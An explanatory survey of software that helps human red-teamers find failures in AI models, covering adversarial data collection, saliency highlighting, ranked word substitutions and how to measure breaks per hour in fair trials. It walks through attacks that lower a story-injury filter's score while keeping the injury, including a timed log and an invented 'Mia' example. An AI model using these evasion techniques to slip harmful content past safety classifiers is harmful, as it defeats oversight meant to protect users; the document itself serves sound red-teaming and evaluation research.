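# Software tools that help people find failures in AI models faster

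## What human adversaries do and which parts of the work software can assist

Developers of AI models pay or recruit people, called human adversaries, to find inputs on which those models fail. The model under attack is the target model, and an input that draws a wrong or forbidden output from it is a break. Developers train the model on some breaks so that it handles similar inputs correctly, and keep others for testing. Language researchers call this practice adversarial data collection, and companies that test chat models before release call it red teaming. The search is slow and expensive, so since about 2018 researchers have built software to speed it up. Some tools highlight the words that affect the target model most, while others rank substitutes for a word or draft whole examples for the person to edit.

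A model can score well on an ordinary test and still fail on inputs the test did not contain. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a web platform where people try to fool language models, and argued that for critical systems the worst case matters much more than the average.

Programs can also search for failures, and at lower cost than people. But a small change to the wording of a text can change the correct answer, so someone has to check whether the model is wrong or the question has changed. When Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) ran an automatic paraphraser on paragraph-length quiz questions in *Trick Me If You Can*, only 3 percent of the results were valid. Language models have since become much better at writing attacks. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) describe automated attacks as increasingly popular,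 and human panels as expensive but still common.

### The loop of attack, validation and retraining

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) described an early version of the procedure in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with a classifier that labels chat messages as offensive or safe. Crowdworkers wrote messages they considered offensive and tried to get them past the classifier. The team retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, then had the workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the new classifier and the original. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. They averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

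A message that seems to break a model may not reveal a failure, because its writer can be wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) therefore checked the attacks before retraining on them. Their target models judged whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Two other people reviewed every statement that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68 percent of the examples, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.33 percent, so more than a third of the apparent breaks were not confirmed. A team that skips this step trains its model partly on its attackers' mistakes. A break confirmed by people other than its author is a validated break.

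Each round of attacks and retraining tends to make the next one slower. Nie and colleagues' writers spent an average of 199 seconds per verified example in the first round and 355 in the second. The second target was both retrained and a stronger type of model, so either change could have slowed the writers down. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of retraining in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Over 20 rounds, one group of workers attacked a model that never changed, and another attacked a model that was retrained after every round. The share of successful attacks stayed roughly level against the fixed model and fell against the retrained one. Tired or uninspired workers would have done worse against both, so the drop came from the improvement in the target.

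The same experiment gives a reason to keep looking for breaks as they become harder to find, because the benefit came late. For the first four rounds, examples that people wrote without seeing a model made better training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against its own successive versions did better, making 26 percent fewer errors on a test written by experts. Checking also removed many examples. Workers wrote 11,000 statements against the retrained model, and 6,911 passed.

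Stronger target models also push people towards failures that are harder to confirm. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) had people write reading questions against three models, each stronger than the last. The writers beat the weakest model 59.4 percent of the time, the next 47.1 percent and the strongest 44.0 percent. The share of questions that at least one of three other people could answer as the writer intended also fell, from 87.95 to 82.63 percent.

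### One break from start to finish

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and scores how likely the fourth is to introduce an injury, from 0 to 1. A break is a fourth sentence that introduces an injury but scores below a set limit.

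A published, timed log of one attack begins at 3:27 in the afternoon with a story in which a character scans some rubble through binoculars and thinks there may be a survivor. In the fourth sentence, the narrator had expected to "search over a hundred bodies in that building alone". The filter scored this at 0.67, so it had caught the implied deaths. By 3:35 the writer had replaced several words in the opening with the software's suggestions, including "rifle" for "binoculars", and the score had fallen to 0.27. More replacements brought it to 0.066. The writer then added a hopeful clause by hand about finding one survivor, which raised the score to 0.11. Using suggested words in the new clause cut it to 0.0059, and another hand edit raised it to 0.072. A last series of changes brought it to 0.002 at 3:50, just under the limit for this version of the filter, and the writer submitted the text,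 which had still included the hundred bodies a minute earlier.

Human adversaries do five kinds of work: they think of a weakness, find a wording that might expose it, see how the model reacts, judge whether the failure is real, and record it.

The log shows little of the writer's thinking, because the writer began from a seed, a starting example that already contained an injury. The idea is easier to see in another text from the same study, where a character promises to send a message about the weather if he manages to wound his enemy. In the fourth sentence, a message arrives that forecasts snow. Nothing in that sentence is violent, so a reader has to remember the promise to understand that the enemy was wounded. Such ideas come partly from knowing how models fail. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) observed an expert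 who remembered research on models' trouble with negation and used it. Practice on the target model may also help. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) recommends dry runs before collection starts, so that writers can form first guesses about the model's weak points.

The writer spent most of the 23 logged minutes on wording, which depended on the score. Two of the writer's edits made the text easier for the filter to catch, and nobody could have known that from reading it.

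People judging whether a text describes an injury need a definition of injury. Ziegler and colleagues counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. In their final tests, a separate pair of contractors labelled each rewritten text, and a third person settled disagreements. Labellers disagreed on 0.39 percent of ordinary story excerpts and on 10.2 percent of adversarial ones. Some of this disagreement comes from the task itself, since a writer who keeps lowering the score while keeping the injury will often end up near the border of the definition.

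Keeping records of individual breaks helps a team understand the model. Nie and colleagues asked each writer who fooled the model why it had failed. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues kept the full edit history of every question and used it to look for recurring failures. With such records, a team can group breaks that share an underlying weakness into failure types.

### What each kind of tool saves

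In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) observe that people can quickly see whether a test is valid but are slow to write new ones, while a language model produces hundreds of tests, many of them invalid. Most of the software therefore helps write the tests and leaves the judging to people.

The simplest tool is a live display of the target model's output, which saves people the work of finding out how the model reacts. Dinan and colleagues' workers saw only whether the classifier had marked a message as acceptable. Nie and colleagues showed the probability of each label. *Trick Me If You Can* showed question writers the system's five best guesses, updated as they typed. One writer saw the system correctly answer "Brahms" from the words "Variations on a Theme". The writer replaced the title with the original German, and the system no longer got the answer.

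Saliency highlighting helps with wording by marking the words that affect the output most, which shows the writer where to edit but not what to write instead. A token substitution list suggests replacements. In Ziegler and colleagues' tool, the writer clicks on a word, an assistant model (a model that helps the adversary, separate from the target) generates plausible alternatives, and the software sorts them by how far each one lowers the target's score.

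*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called a generative annotation assistant. The person marks an answer in a passage, the assistant drafts a question to go with it, and the person accepts, edits or discards the draft. This saves the person from writing each question from scratch, and an odd draft can also suggest a way to make the model fail.

In AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's system, an assistant model reads a handful of existing tests and writes dozens of similar ones. The software runs them all on the target model and lists the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid tests, which guide the next batch. This saves the person from wording each test and from much of the trial and error. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the person still has to choose topics, write the first tests and organise the results. Their extended version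 lets the person ask for tests in plain language and displays the topics covered so far as a tree, with counts of passes and failures. It also adds a "Not Sure" verdict, one of the few features in this literature aimed at judging results, which sends doubtful cases to a folder for later review.

Software usually helps people who test chat models by suggesting rewrites of their prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the person writes a short portrait of an imagined user, and an assistant model rewrites a seed prompt as that user might put it. All 11 practitioners in the study were surprised by some of the directions the rewrites took, so the tool saves testers some of the work of coming up with ideas as well as wording them.

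### Which access each tool needs

A team can run these tools only if it can get the information they need from the target model. That information may be gradients, scores or answers, and gradients require the most access. A gradient measures how the output would shift if the numbers that represent a word inside the model changed slightly, and computing it requires the model's weights. Scores are the probabilities or confidence values that come with an output. Answers are the output alone, either a label or a piece of text. Purpura and colleagues note that people who attack closed systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini have only the external interface, which rules out gradients.

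| Tool family | Labour it mainly saves | Least access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Live display | Seeing the reaction | Answers; scores give finer feedback |
| Saliency highlighting | Finding a wording (where to edit) | Scores, though most tools use gradients |
| Token substitution list | Finding a wording (what to put there) | Scores |
| Generated drafts | Finding a wording, some thinking | None to write a draft; answers or scores to put promising drafts first |
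| Proposed tests | Finding a wording, seeing reactions in bulk | Answers, as pass or fail; scores improve the ranking |
| Suggested rewrites | Thinking of a weakness, finding a wording | Answers |

Saliency is usually computed with gradients but doesn't require them. *Trick Me If You Can* defines a word's importance as the drop in the model's probability when that word is removed. Anyone who can read the probability can measure this drop by deleting one word at a time and rerunning the model. Gradients approximate it with far less computing. One of the study's targets was a search engine, which has no such gradients, and the words highlighted for it came from the engine's own record of which words had matched.

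More access to the target model allows a tool to order its generated drafts better. Bartolo and colleagues' assistant could order drafts by its own confidence, which requires nothing from the target. It could also put first the drafts that the target answered worst, which requires the target's answers, or those on which the target was least certain, which requires the target's scores.

### What "unassisted" usually means

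Most studies that compare people with and without a tool let both groups see the model's output as they work. Ziegler and colleagues' unassisted writers could check the filter's score on a web page. Ribeiro and Lundberg went further and added live output to the older methods they compared with AdaTest. Experts using a rival method got real-time scoring, and non-experts got new predictions at every keystroke. Ziegler and colleagues report their gain in minutes per break, while Ribeiro and Lundberg report theirs in failures found per minute. Both are gains over a person who can already see how the model's output changes.

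*Models in the Loop* offers a rare comparison between people who saw the target's answers live and people who saw nothing of the target. The first group needed 4,863 seconds per validated break, and the second needed 11,537. The live view does not account for all of that difference, because the people who had it also earned a bonus for every validated break, while the others were writing ordinary questions and had no reason to attack anything. Still, a team whose adversaries cannot see the target's output has good reason to add that view first, because most of the measured gains from other tools were obtained with it already in place.

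## How to measure whether a tool raises breaks per hour

A tool is worth having if people find more validated breaks per hour with it than without it. Studies report this gain in several ways, and the same experiment can show a large gain on one measure and a small one on another.

### Four measures and how they relate

Suppose a group of people spends H hours writing n examples, and b of those examples turn out to be validated breaks. Their time per example is H/n, and the share of examples that are validated breaks is b/n. Dividing the time by the share gives the time per validated break:

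H/b = (H/n) ÷ (b/n)

Breaks per hour is the inverse of that figure, b/H. If an example takes two minutes on average and one in ten is a validated break, each break takes 20 minutes on average, so the group finds three an hour.

The formula holds only when the time per example is a mean. Many studies instead report the median, the middle value in an ordered list. If nine examples take one minute each and a tenth takes eleven, the total is 20 minutes, the mean is two minutes, and the median is one. If one of the ten is a validated break, finding it took 20 minutes, but dividing the median by the share of examples that are validated breaks (one in ten) gives only ten minutes.

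Dividing the median time per example by the share of examples that are validated breaks can understate the time per validated break, as Bartolo and colleagues' comparison of workers with and without a live view of the target shows. With the live view, the median was 61.5 seconds and the share was 1.86 percent. Dividing them gives about 3,300 seconds per validated break, but the published figure is 4,863. A mean of about 90 seconds per example would account for the gap. Without the live view, the median was 57.2 seconds and the share was 0.63 percent, which gives about 9,100 seconds per break, against a published 11,537. Using medians also distorts the comparison between the two groups, since it makes the live view look like a 2.7-fold gain, while the published figures give 2.4-fold.

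The median time describes the typical example well, because it barely changes if a worker leaves the page open over lunch. But slow attempts also use up a team's time, and a tool may help most with those. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time people spent attacking a filter by the number of successes. Using totals also counts the hours of people who find nothing and so have no time per break to average.

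### Person-hours and clock hours

When several people work on one attack, the team has to count everyone's time. The three annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* wrote 100 questions against a fixed model, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of two or three. They multiplied the length of each session by the number of people in it, so their published times are in person-seconds. Dividing by the group size gives the elapsed time.

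| People in session | Questions | Successes | Person-seconds per question | Person-seconds per success | Clock seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 659 | 1,537 | 1,537 |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 1,426 | 2,778 | 1,389 |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 1,580 | 4,424 | 1,475 |

Pairs and groups of three both produced successes in less elapsed time than a person working alone, but each success took 1.8 times as much labour in pairs and 2.9 times as much in threes. The annotators describe pairs as "almost as efficient" as one person, which is true only of elapsed time. Pairs fooled the model with 51 percent of their questions, compared with 43 percent for one person, but each question took more than twice as much labour. The annotators also found working in pairs less tedious, which may matter over a long project.

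These are small numbers, and the annotators did not assign sessions at random. The successes are also the ones the platform marked, before anyone validated them. The platform accepted a model's answer as correct if its word overlap with the annotator's own answer scored above 40 percent, and the annotators thought this rule had hidden ten real failures. In one case, the platform accepted 3:30 pm as a walkway's closing time when the correct answer was 6:00 pm. Adding the five hidden failures from the solo sessions would cut the solo time from 1,537 seconds per success to about 1,240, so a change in the marking rule can be mistaken for the effect of a useful new tool.

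A trial of software should count hours the same way. The total should include the time people spend waiting for suggestions and any time an engineer spends sitting with the human adversaries and adjusting the tool for them.

### Setting up a fair trial

The team first has to decide what the comparison group may use. If only the people with the new tool can see the target's output live, the trial measures the combined effect of the live view and the tool. Participants may also use outside help. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because people in the comparison group can get an AI system much more easily than a trial drug. The interviewees' remedies included restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial, when people could admit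 to using AI without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data.

The team should then randomize who uses the tool, or when. Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,931 workers to one of their experimental set-ups. A smaller team can instead randomize which days each person uses the tool. Ziegler and colleagues compared four versions of their filter by switching each contractor to another version every day, in an order randomized for each contractor. They ran the comparison for 14 days so that every contractor would spend at least three days on each version.

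Assigning days to conditions lets a team compare each person with themselves, which helps because some attackers are much better than others. But people carry over what they learn. Someone who sees on Monday which words lower the filter's score can type those words without the tool on Tuesday. Assigning each person to a single condition avoids this but requires more people. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested sorting people by experience first and randomising within each level, so that the experts don't all end up in one condition by chance.

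Everyone needs practice before timing begins, including the people who will work without the tool. A short trial of an unfamiliar tool measures its effect on beginners. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from an AI system, but thought the same person might succeed with it after six months of learning.

Both conditions need the same starting texts, the same pay and the same standard for a break. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, a text got through a filter if it scored below a limit, which ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021 across filters. The software rescaled the scores so that every limit appeared as 0.05. The contractors did not know which filter they were attacking, so they had no reason to try harder against one they believed to be weak. People know whether they are using a tool, so some of a measured gain may come from their expectations. But a team can hide which version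 of a tool someone has, as Bartolo and colleagues did with their question generators.

The trial should give each condition equal time and let the number of breaks vary. If everyone had to find ten breaks in each condition, people who struggled in one condition would spend many more hours there and dominate its total. Ziegler and colleagues chose equal time to avoid this, because contractors might differ in which filter they found hard. Their contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes without activity. A cut-off like this excludes time away from work, but it can also exclude time spent thinking. If people think for longer when they have no suggestions, the cut-off makes the unassisted condition seem faster than it was.

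After the search, validators should judge the submissions without knowing which condition each came from. They will still disagree with each other. Bartolo and colleagues collected three judgements on every question, and agreement between validators was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If the validators work through one mixed queue, a strict or tired validator affects both conditions alike.

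The result also needs an interval that allows for differences between people, commonly computed with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new group at random from the people in the trial, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The analyst should redraw people rather than individual breaks, because one talented attacker may have found a quarter of the breaks, and the next trial may not include anyone like that. Such intervals can be wide. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that retraining their filter multiplied the time an unassisted contractor needed per break by 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

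### A worked example

Suppose a team runs this trial with 40 person-hours in each condition and gets these invented results:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 220 | 2.2 |
| Validated breaks | 80 | 130 | 1.6 |
| Share validated | 80% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Minutes per validated break | 30 | 18.5 | 0.62 |
| Breaks per hour | 2 | 3.25 | 1.6 |

The tool more than doubles the number of submissions, but a smaller share of them pass validation, so breaks per hour rise by a factor of about 1.6. Counting submissions would therefore overstate how much the tool helps.

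Validators also need time to check the extra submissions. If checking takes six person-minutes per submission, the team spends 10 hours checking without the tool and 22 with it. Counting both searching and checking time, the team gets 1.6 validated breaks per hour without the tool and 2.1 with it, so the gain falls to a factor of 1.3. Checking is also a bottleneck at software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made people more productive at coding, but output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

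Now suppose the tool took 200 person-hours to build. An hour of searching with the tool yields as many breaks as 1.625 hours without it, so it saves 0.625 hours. The team recovers the 200 hours after 200 ÷ 0.625 = 320 hours of assisted searching. In general, if C is the cost of building the tool in hours and g is the gain in breaks per hour, the break-even point is:

break-even hours = C ÷ (g − 1)

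If the team uses the gain in submissions, 2.2, the formula gives a break-even point of 167 hours, about half the real figure. Including the validators' time raises the break-even point to about 415 hours of searching. If engineers, attackers and validators earn different wages, the team should do the same calculation in money and add the cost of running the assistant model.

If breaks arrived independently of each other, counts of 80 and 130 would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.1 for the gain, and differences between people would widen it. The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from about 170 to 870 hours. A team planning a few thousand hours of attacks can go ahead with building a tool, but a team planning 300 hours would do better to borrow one.

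### What spoils a trial and how to notice it

If everyone works without the tool for a week and then switches to it, any improvement from practice will be counted as an effect of the tool. In the solo sessions of the group-annotation study, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 44, 50 and then 61 percent over four sessions, even though the tool and target stayed the same. The team can detect learning by looking for a rise from session to session within one condition. If half the people start with the tool and half without, the team can also check for carry-over. If people learned tricks from the tool, those who had it first will do unusually well after they stop using it.

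If the target model changes partway through, the hours before and after the change are hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues changed their target while collecting training data to get more varied attacks, but kept their timed comparison separate. A model hosted by another company may change without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse more requests while its name stayed the same. If both conditions run side by side, such a change affects them equally and they can still be compared, although the result then covers more than one version of the target. If the conditions run in different months, the change can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Rerunning a fixed set of old breaks every morning will reveal most changes in the target. The assistant model needs a similar check, since an update to it would affect only the people using the tool.

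Near-duplicates inflate the count when a tool makes it easy to submit one attack many times with a different name or place. In the invented trial, suppose 30 of the 130 assisted breaks and 5 of the 80 unassisted ones were close copies of others. Removing them leaves 100 assisted breaks and 75 unassisted ones, and the gain drops from 1.6 to 1.3. The team should decide what counts as a copy before it sees any results, and someone who does not know which breaks were assisted should apply the rule. Breaks with different wording can still come from one weakness, and only a count of failure types will reveal this.

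### Why people's own estimates are not enough

People who use a tool can say whether it makes the work more pleasant. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors found the task much more frustrating without their tool, and a team might keep a tool for that reason alone. But users can be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster or slower.

People can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up, as a randomised trial in software development found. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They ran it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards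 believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38 percent.

The trial measured the effect as the expected time with AI divided by the expected time without it, minus one. A result of plus 19 percent means that a developer completed about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour. Developers recorded their own time on each task. They could report those times accurately and still misjudge the tool's effect, because estimating it required them to imagine how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

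The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the work done. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, later found that developers in this trial wrote more lines of code when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. A study that counted lines would have reported a productivity gain, even though developers took longer with AI. Counting submissions would similarly overstate how much a tool helps human adversaries.

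The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and newer ones do better. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Some also ran agents on one task while working on another, and could not say how long either took.

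Human adversaries who are used to an assistant may do the same. A team can limit the problem by assigning the starting texts itself, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit the tool, and by recording who drops out of each condition.

People now report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people reported median increases of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. A separate note by METR (2026) helps explain the difference by distinguishing the speed-up on tasks people would have done anyway, the speed-up on tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of what they produce. People with AI take on more of the work it speeds up, and some of that work was not worth doing before. A tool for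 finding breaks can have the same effect. If it makes one kind of break easy to find, people will collect that kind, and the time they would have needed to find those breaks by hand overstates the time the tool saved.

Kwa instead estimated the effect of recent tools from the amount of code merged. Contributors at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half of a researcher's job and nothing else had sped up, the researcher's total output would have increased about 2.8 times under standard economic models. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

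In November 2026, METR tried a design in which everyone works with AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A team whose adversaries already rely on an assistant can test a new one the same way, by giving it to a random half of them while the others keep the old one.

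## Word highlighting and ranked word substitutions

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the contractors attacking its story filter two aids, saliency highlighting and a token substitution list. Ziegler and colleagues explain that most earlier projects had chosen tasks on which unaided people could easily fool the model. Their own contractors began to struggle after the first retraining, so the team built software to help them.

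Word highlighting and ranked word substitutions date from a time when people usually tested small text classifiers that output a single score. They are still the clearest example of software that helps only with wording. Redwood timed people working with and without them.

### How highlighting works

Highlighting is older than ranked word substitution. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues highlighted the words that led to the system's guesses, so quiz writers could see which clue had given the answer away. They built a display partly because, in a specialised field, it is often easier to make than a program that writes good questions. They also hoped that programs could later learn from people's tricks, for example by training on their edits.

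Redwood computed its highlights from gradients. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classifier turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If f is the classifier's output and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, Redwood's saliency for that token was the magnitude of the gradient:

sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, giving the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. The gradient's magnitude, sᵢ, is the highest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves in any direction, so moving the embedding a small distance ε changes the output by at most about ε × sᵢ. A single backward pass through the classifier gives the gradient for every token, so highlighting a text takes little more computation than scoring it. Redwood's interface marked the tokens with the highest sᵢ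 in yellow.

The highlight is a rough guide to where an edit might matter. It shows the gradient's magnitude but not its direction, so changing a yellow token may raise the score as easily as lower it. The gradient also describes the effect of tiny movements, while swapping "sword" for "spear" jumps from one embedding to another. A token can have a steep gradient even if no real word lies in the useful direction.

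Such a display should highlight tokens by their rank within each text, not by a fixed cut-off. A classifier usually converts an internal score into a probability p with a logistic function, so every token's gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.002 when p is 0.002, which is roughly where Redwood set its strictest limits. With a fixed cut-off, the yellow highlighting would fade as the writer approached those limits. Ranking avoids this because the factor is the same for every token in a text and doesn't change their order.

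### How the substitution list works

Redwood's software got its substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. The software ranked the candidates by scoring the text with each one in place. Writers could also click between two tokens to get words to insert there.

A published screenshot shows a scene in which a character loses his sword in a fight. The filter scores the text at 68.08 percent, and the writer has to bring it below 5 percent. The list of alternatives for "sword" includes katana, machete, scythe, hammer and spear, all of which fit the sentence.

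The masked model keeps the text readable and the filter ranks the substitutions, but neither checks that somebody still gets hurt. The easiest way to lower an injury score is to remove the injury, so a good filter will tend to put words that do this near the top of the list. The study's lead author told Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the person's job is to find substitutions that have a big effect and still leave the injury in place.

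In an invented example, a story begins, "Mia ran out to meet the post van. It had rained all morning. She jumped the last three stairs." The fourth sentence is "She slipped and cut her knee on the gravel." A filter scores it at 0.94, and the limit is 0.05. The word "cut" is highlighted in bright yellow, and clicking on it brings up replacements with the score each would give: "rested" (0.06), "wiped" (0.11), "caught" (0.58) and "scraped" (0.90). The first two would bring the score close to the limit, but with either of them Mia is unhurt. The writer chooses "caught" and continues editing.

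| Edit to the fourth sentence | Where the words came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Supplied | 0.94 |
| "cut" becomes "caught" | List | 0.58 |
| New ending: "and the sock below it was turning red" | Writer | 0.71 |
| "red" becomes "pink" | List | 0.33 |
| "slipped" becomes "landed" | List | 0.17 |
| "new" goes in before "sock" | List | 0.09 |
| "gravel" becomes "step" | List | 0.04 |

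The sentence now reads, "She landed and caught her knee on the step, and the new sock below it was turning pink." A careful reader can tell that Mia is bleeding, but a validator in a hurry might miss it.

The writer's one manual edit raised the score, but it was necessary because "caught" left it unclear whether Mia was hurt. The list would not have suggested this edit. The tool tries one token at a time and keeps the rest of the text fixed, so it misses pairs of changes that work only together. It also puts changes that raise the score at the bottom of the list. A person can accept a higher score for a few minutes because they have an idea of how they will change the sentence next.

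### The timing trial

Redwood ran a small trial in which contractors attacked two versions of the filter with and without the rewriting tools. The baseline version was trained only on story excerpts, while the retrained version was also trained on the breaks from three rounds of attacks. The times below are average minutes per break, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Target | Minutes without the tools | Minutes with the tools | Breaks per hour without | Breaks per hour with | Gain |
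|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline filter | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Retrained filter | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors in the two conditions are independent, the published intervals imply a gain of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 against the baseline filter and 1.1 to 2.5 against the retrained one. So the tools probably helped against both filters, but the trial is too small to tell whether they helped more against the harder one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the team calculated its intervals for assisted attacks by resampling attempts rather than people, according to an earlier version of the paper.

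In that earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues also report a much larger speedup, a factor of 10, based on one contractor who attacked a partly retrained filter before the trial. The contractor produced a break every 20 minutes with the tools, but only one in three and a half hours without them. Because the unassisted rate rested on a single break, two more in the same period would have cut the factor to 3.5. With the tools, the contractor submitted a text every 7 minutes, so only about a third of the submissions turned out to be breaks.

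Published figures for the effect of retraining also differ. In the abstract on the conference's website, Ziegler and colleagues reported that retraining tripled the time people needed without the tools. The final paper gives a factor of 2.2, which is the figure to use. Both versions give the same times for people using the tools. The estimate of the time needed without the tools for the retrained filter is so imprecise that its interval includes 60 minutes, which would be a tripling.

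It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the software. Contractors who used the tools were given a violent excerpt to rewrite. Ziegler told Filan that the excerpt was part of the assistance, since rewriting one takes less creativity than writing a scene from scratch. In the first round of attacks, before the tools existed, people had made up both the opening and the fourth sentence. Ziegler and colleagues do not say which arrangement the unassisted contractors had in the timing trial. In the informal test, the contractor was told to spend up to 30 minutes on each excerpt and to skip the unpromising ones, which suggests that the contractor still received excerpts after the tools were switched off. The timing trial may have worked the same way. If it did not, some of the gain came from the excerpts, which a team could provide without building any software.

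Redwood did not test highlighting and substitution separately, since contractors had either both or neither. Measuring the effect of each would take two more groups of contractors, one with only the highlights and one with only the substitution list.

### How much highlighting might contribute

Attacks on a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative provide some indirect evidence about highlighting. Researchers at University College London trained 43 crowdworkers to change individual words in a review until the classifier got it wrong, while keeping the reviewer's opinion intact. The interface highlighted words according to how much deleting them would change the classifier's confidence. It had no substitution list, so the workers thought of their own replacements. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and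 Griffin, 2022) analyzes each edit in the resulting 170 texts.

Attacks succeeded more often when the replaced words were more salient, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the words' average saliency and success was 0.26, so saliency accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in success. The correlation between saliency and the effect of each round of edits on the classifier's confidence was only 0.12. The workers also showed almost no tendency to start with the most salient words (a correlation of −0.05).

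These numbers don't measure the display's effect, because no group worked without the highlights, and Mozes and colleagues could not be certain that the workers had used them. Replacing words like "great" and "awful" may well have helped, but workers could easily have picked out such words in a film review without highlights.

One might also expect a weak correlation because of how the highlights were calculated. They reflected the effect of deleting a word, but the workers had to replace it, usually with a word of similar meaning, and a good synonym can leave the classifier's confidence almost unchanged. A substitution list avoids this problem by testing each replacement directly. This gives some reason to suspect, but does not show, that the list helped Redwood's contractors more than the highlighting did.

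The classifier's confidence changed most in the first few rounds of edits and little after the sixth. Easy texts drop out early because the attack succeeds, so the later rounds contain mostly harder texts. The small changes in those rounds are therefore weak evidence that people should give up on a text after six tries.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), the original report of the experiment, compared people's edits with those of automatic attacks. It found that people's edits were about as natural but did not preserve the review's opinion as well. People ran the classifier an average of 10.9 times per text, while one of the automatic attacks needed about 140,000 runs for each success.

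All the attacks tended to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but people did this less than any of the programs. On average, a person's replacement was a little over half as common as the original word, while a replacement chosen by TextFooler, one of the programs, was about a twelfth as common. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of three of the four programs.

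A substitution list lies between the two. The program tries many words, but only in the place the person has picked, and the person rejects the ones that spoil the text. If the list tries 50 candidates, one click runs the target more times than a person in the film review study did for a whole attack. The extra runs matter a good deal when each one costs money, but hardly at all with a small classifier on the person's own computer.

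The list may also introduce some of the odd phrasing found in automatic attacks. In the timed log of an attack on Redwood's filter, the sentence gained more and more odd phrases, such as "perchance encounter That Lone Wanderer", as the writer accepted suggestions. A filter trained on such texts could learn to flag odd phrasing without getting any better at recognising injuries.

### Three rounds of breaks and what retraining did

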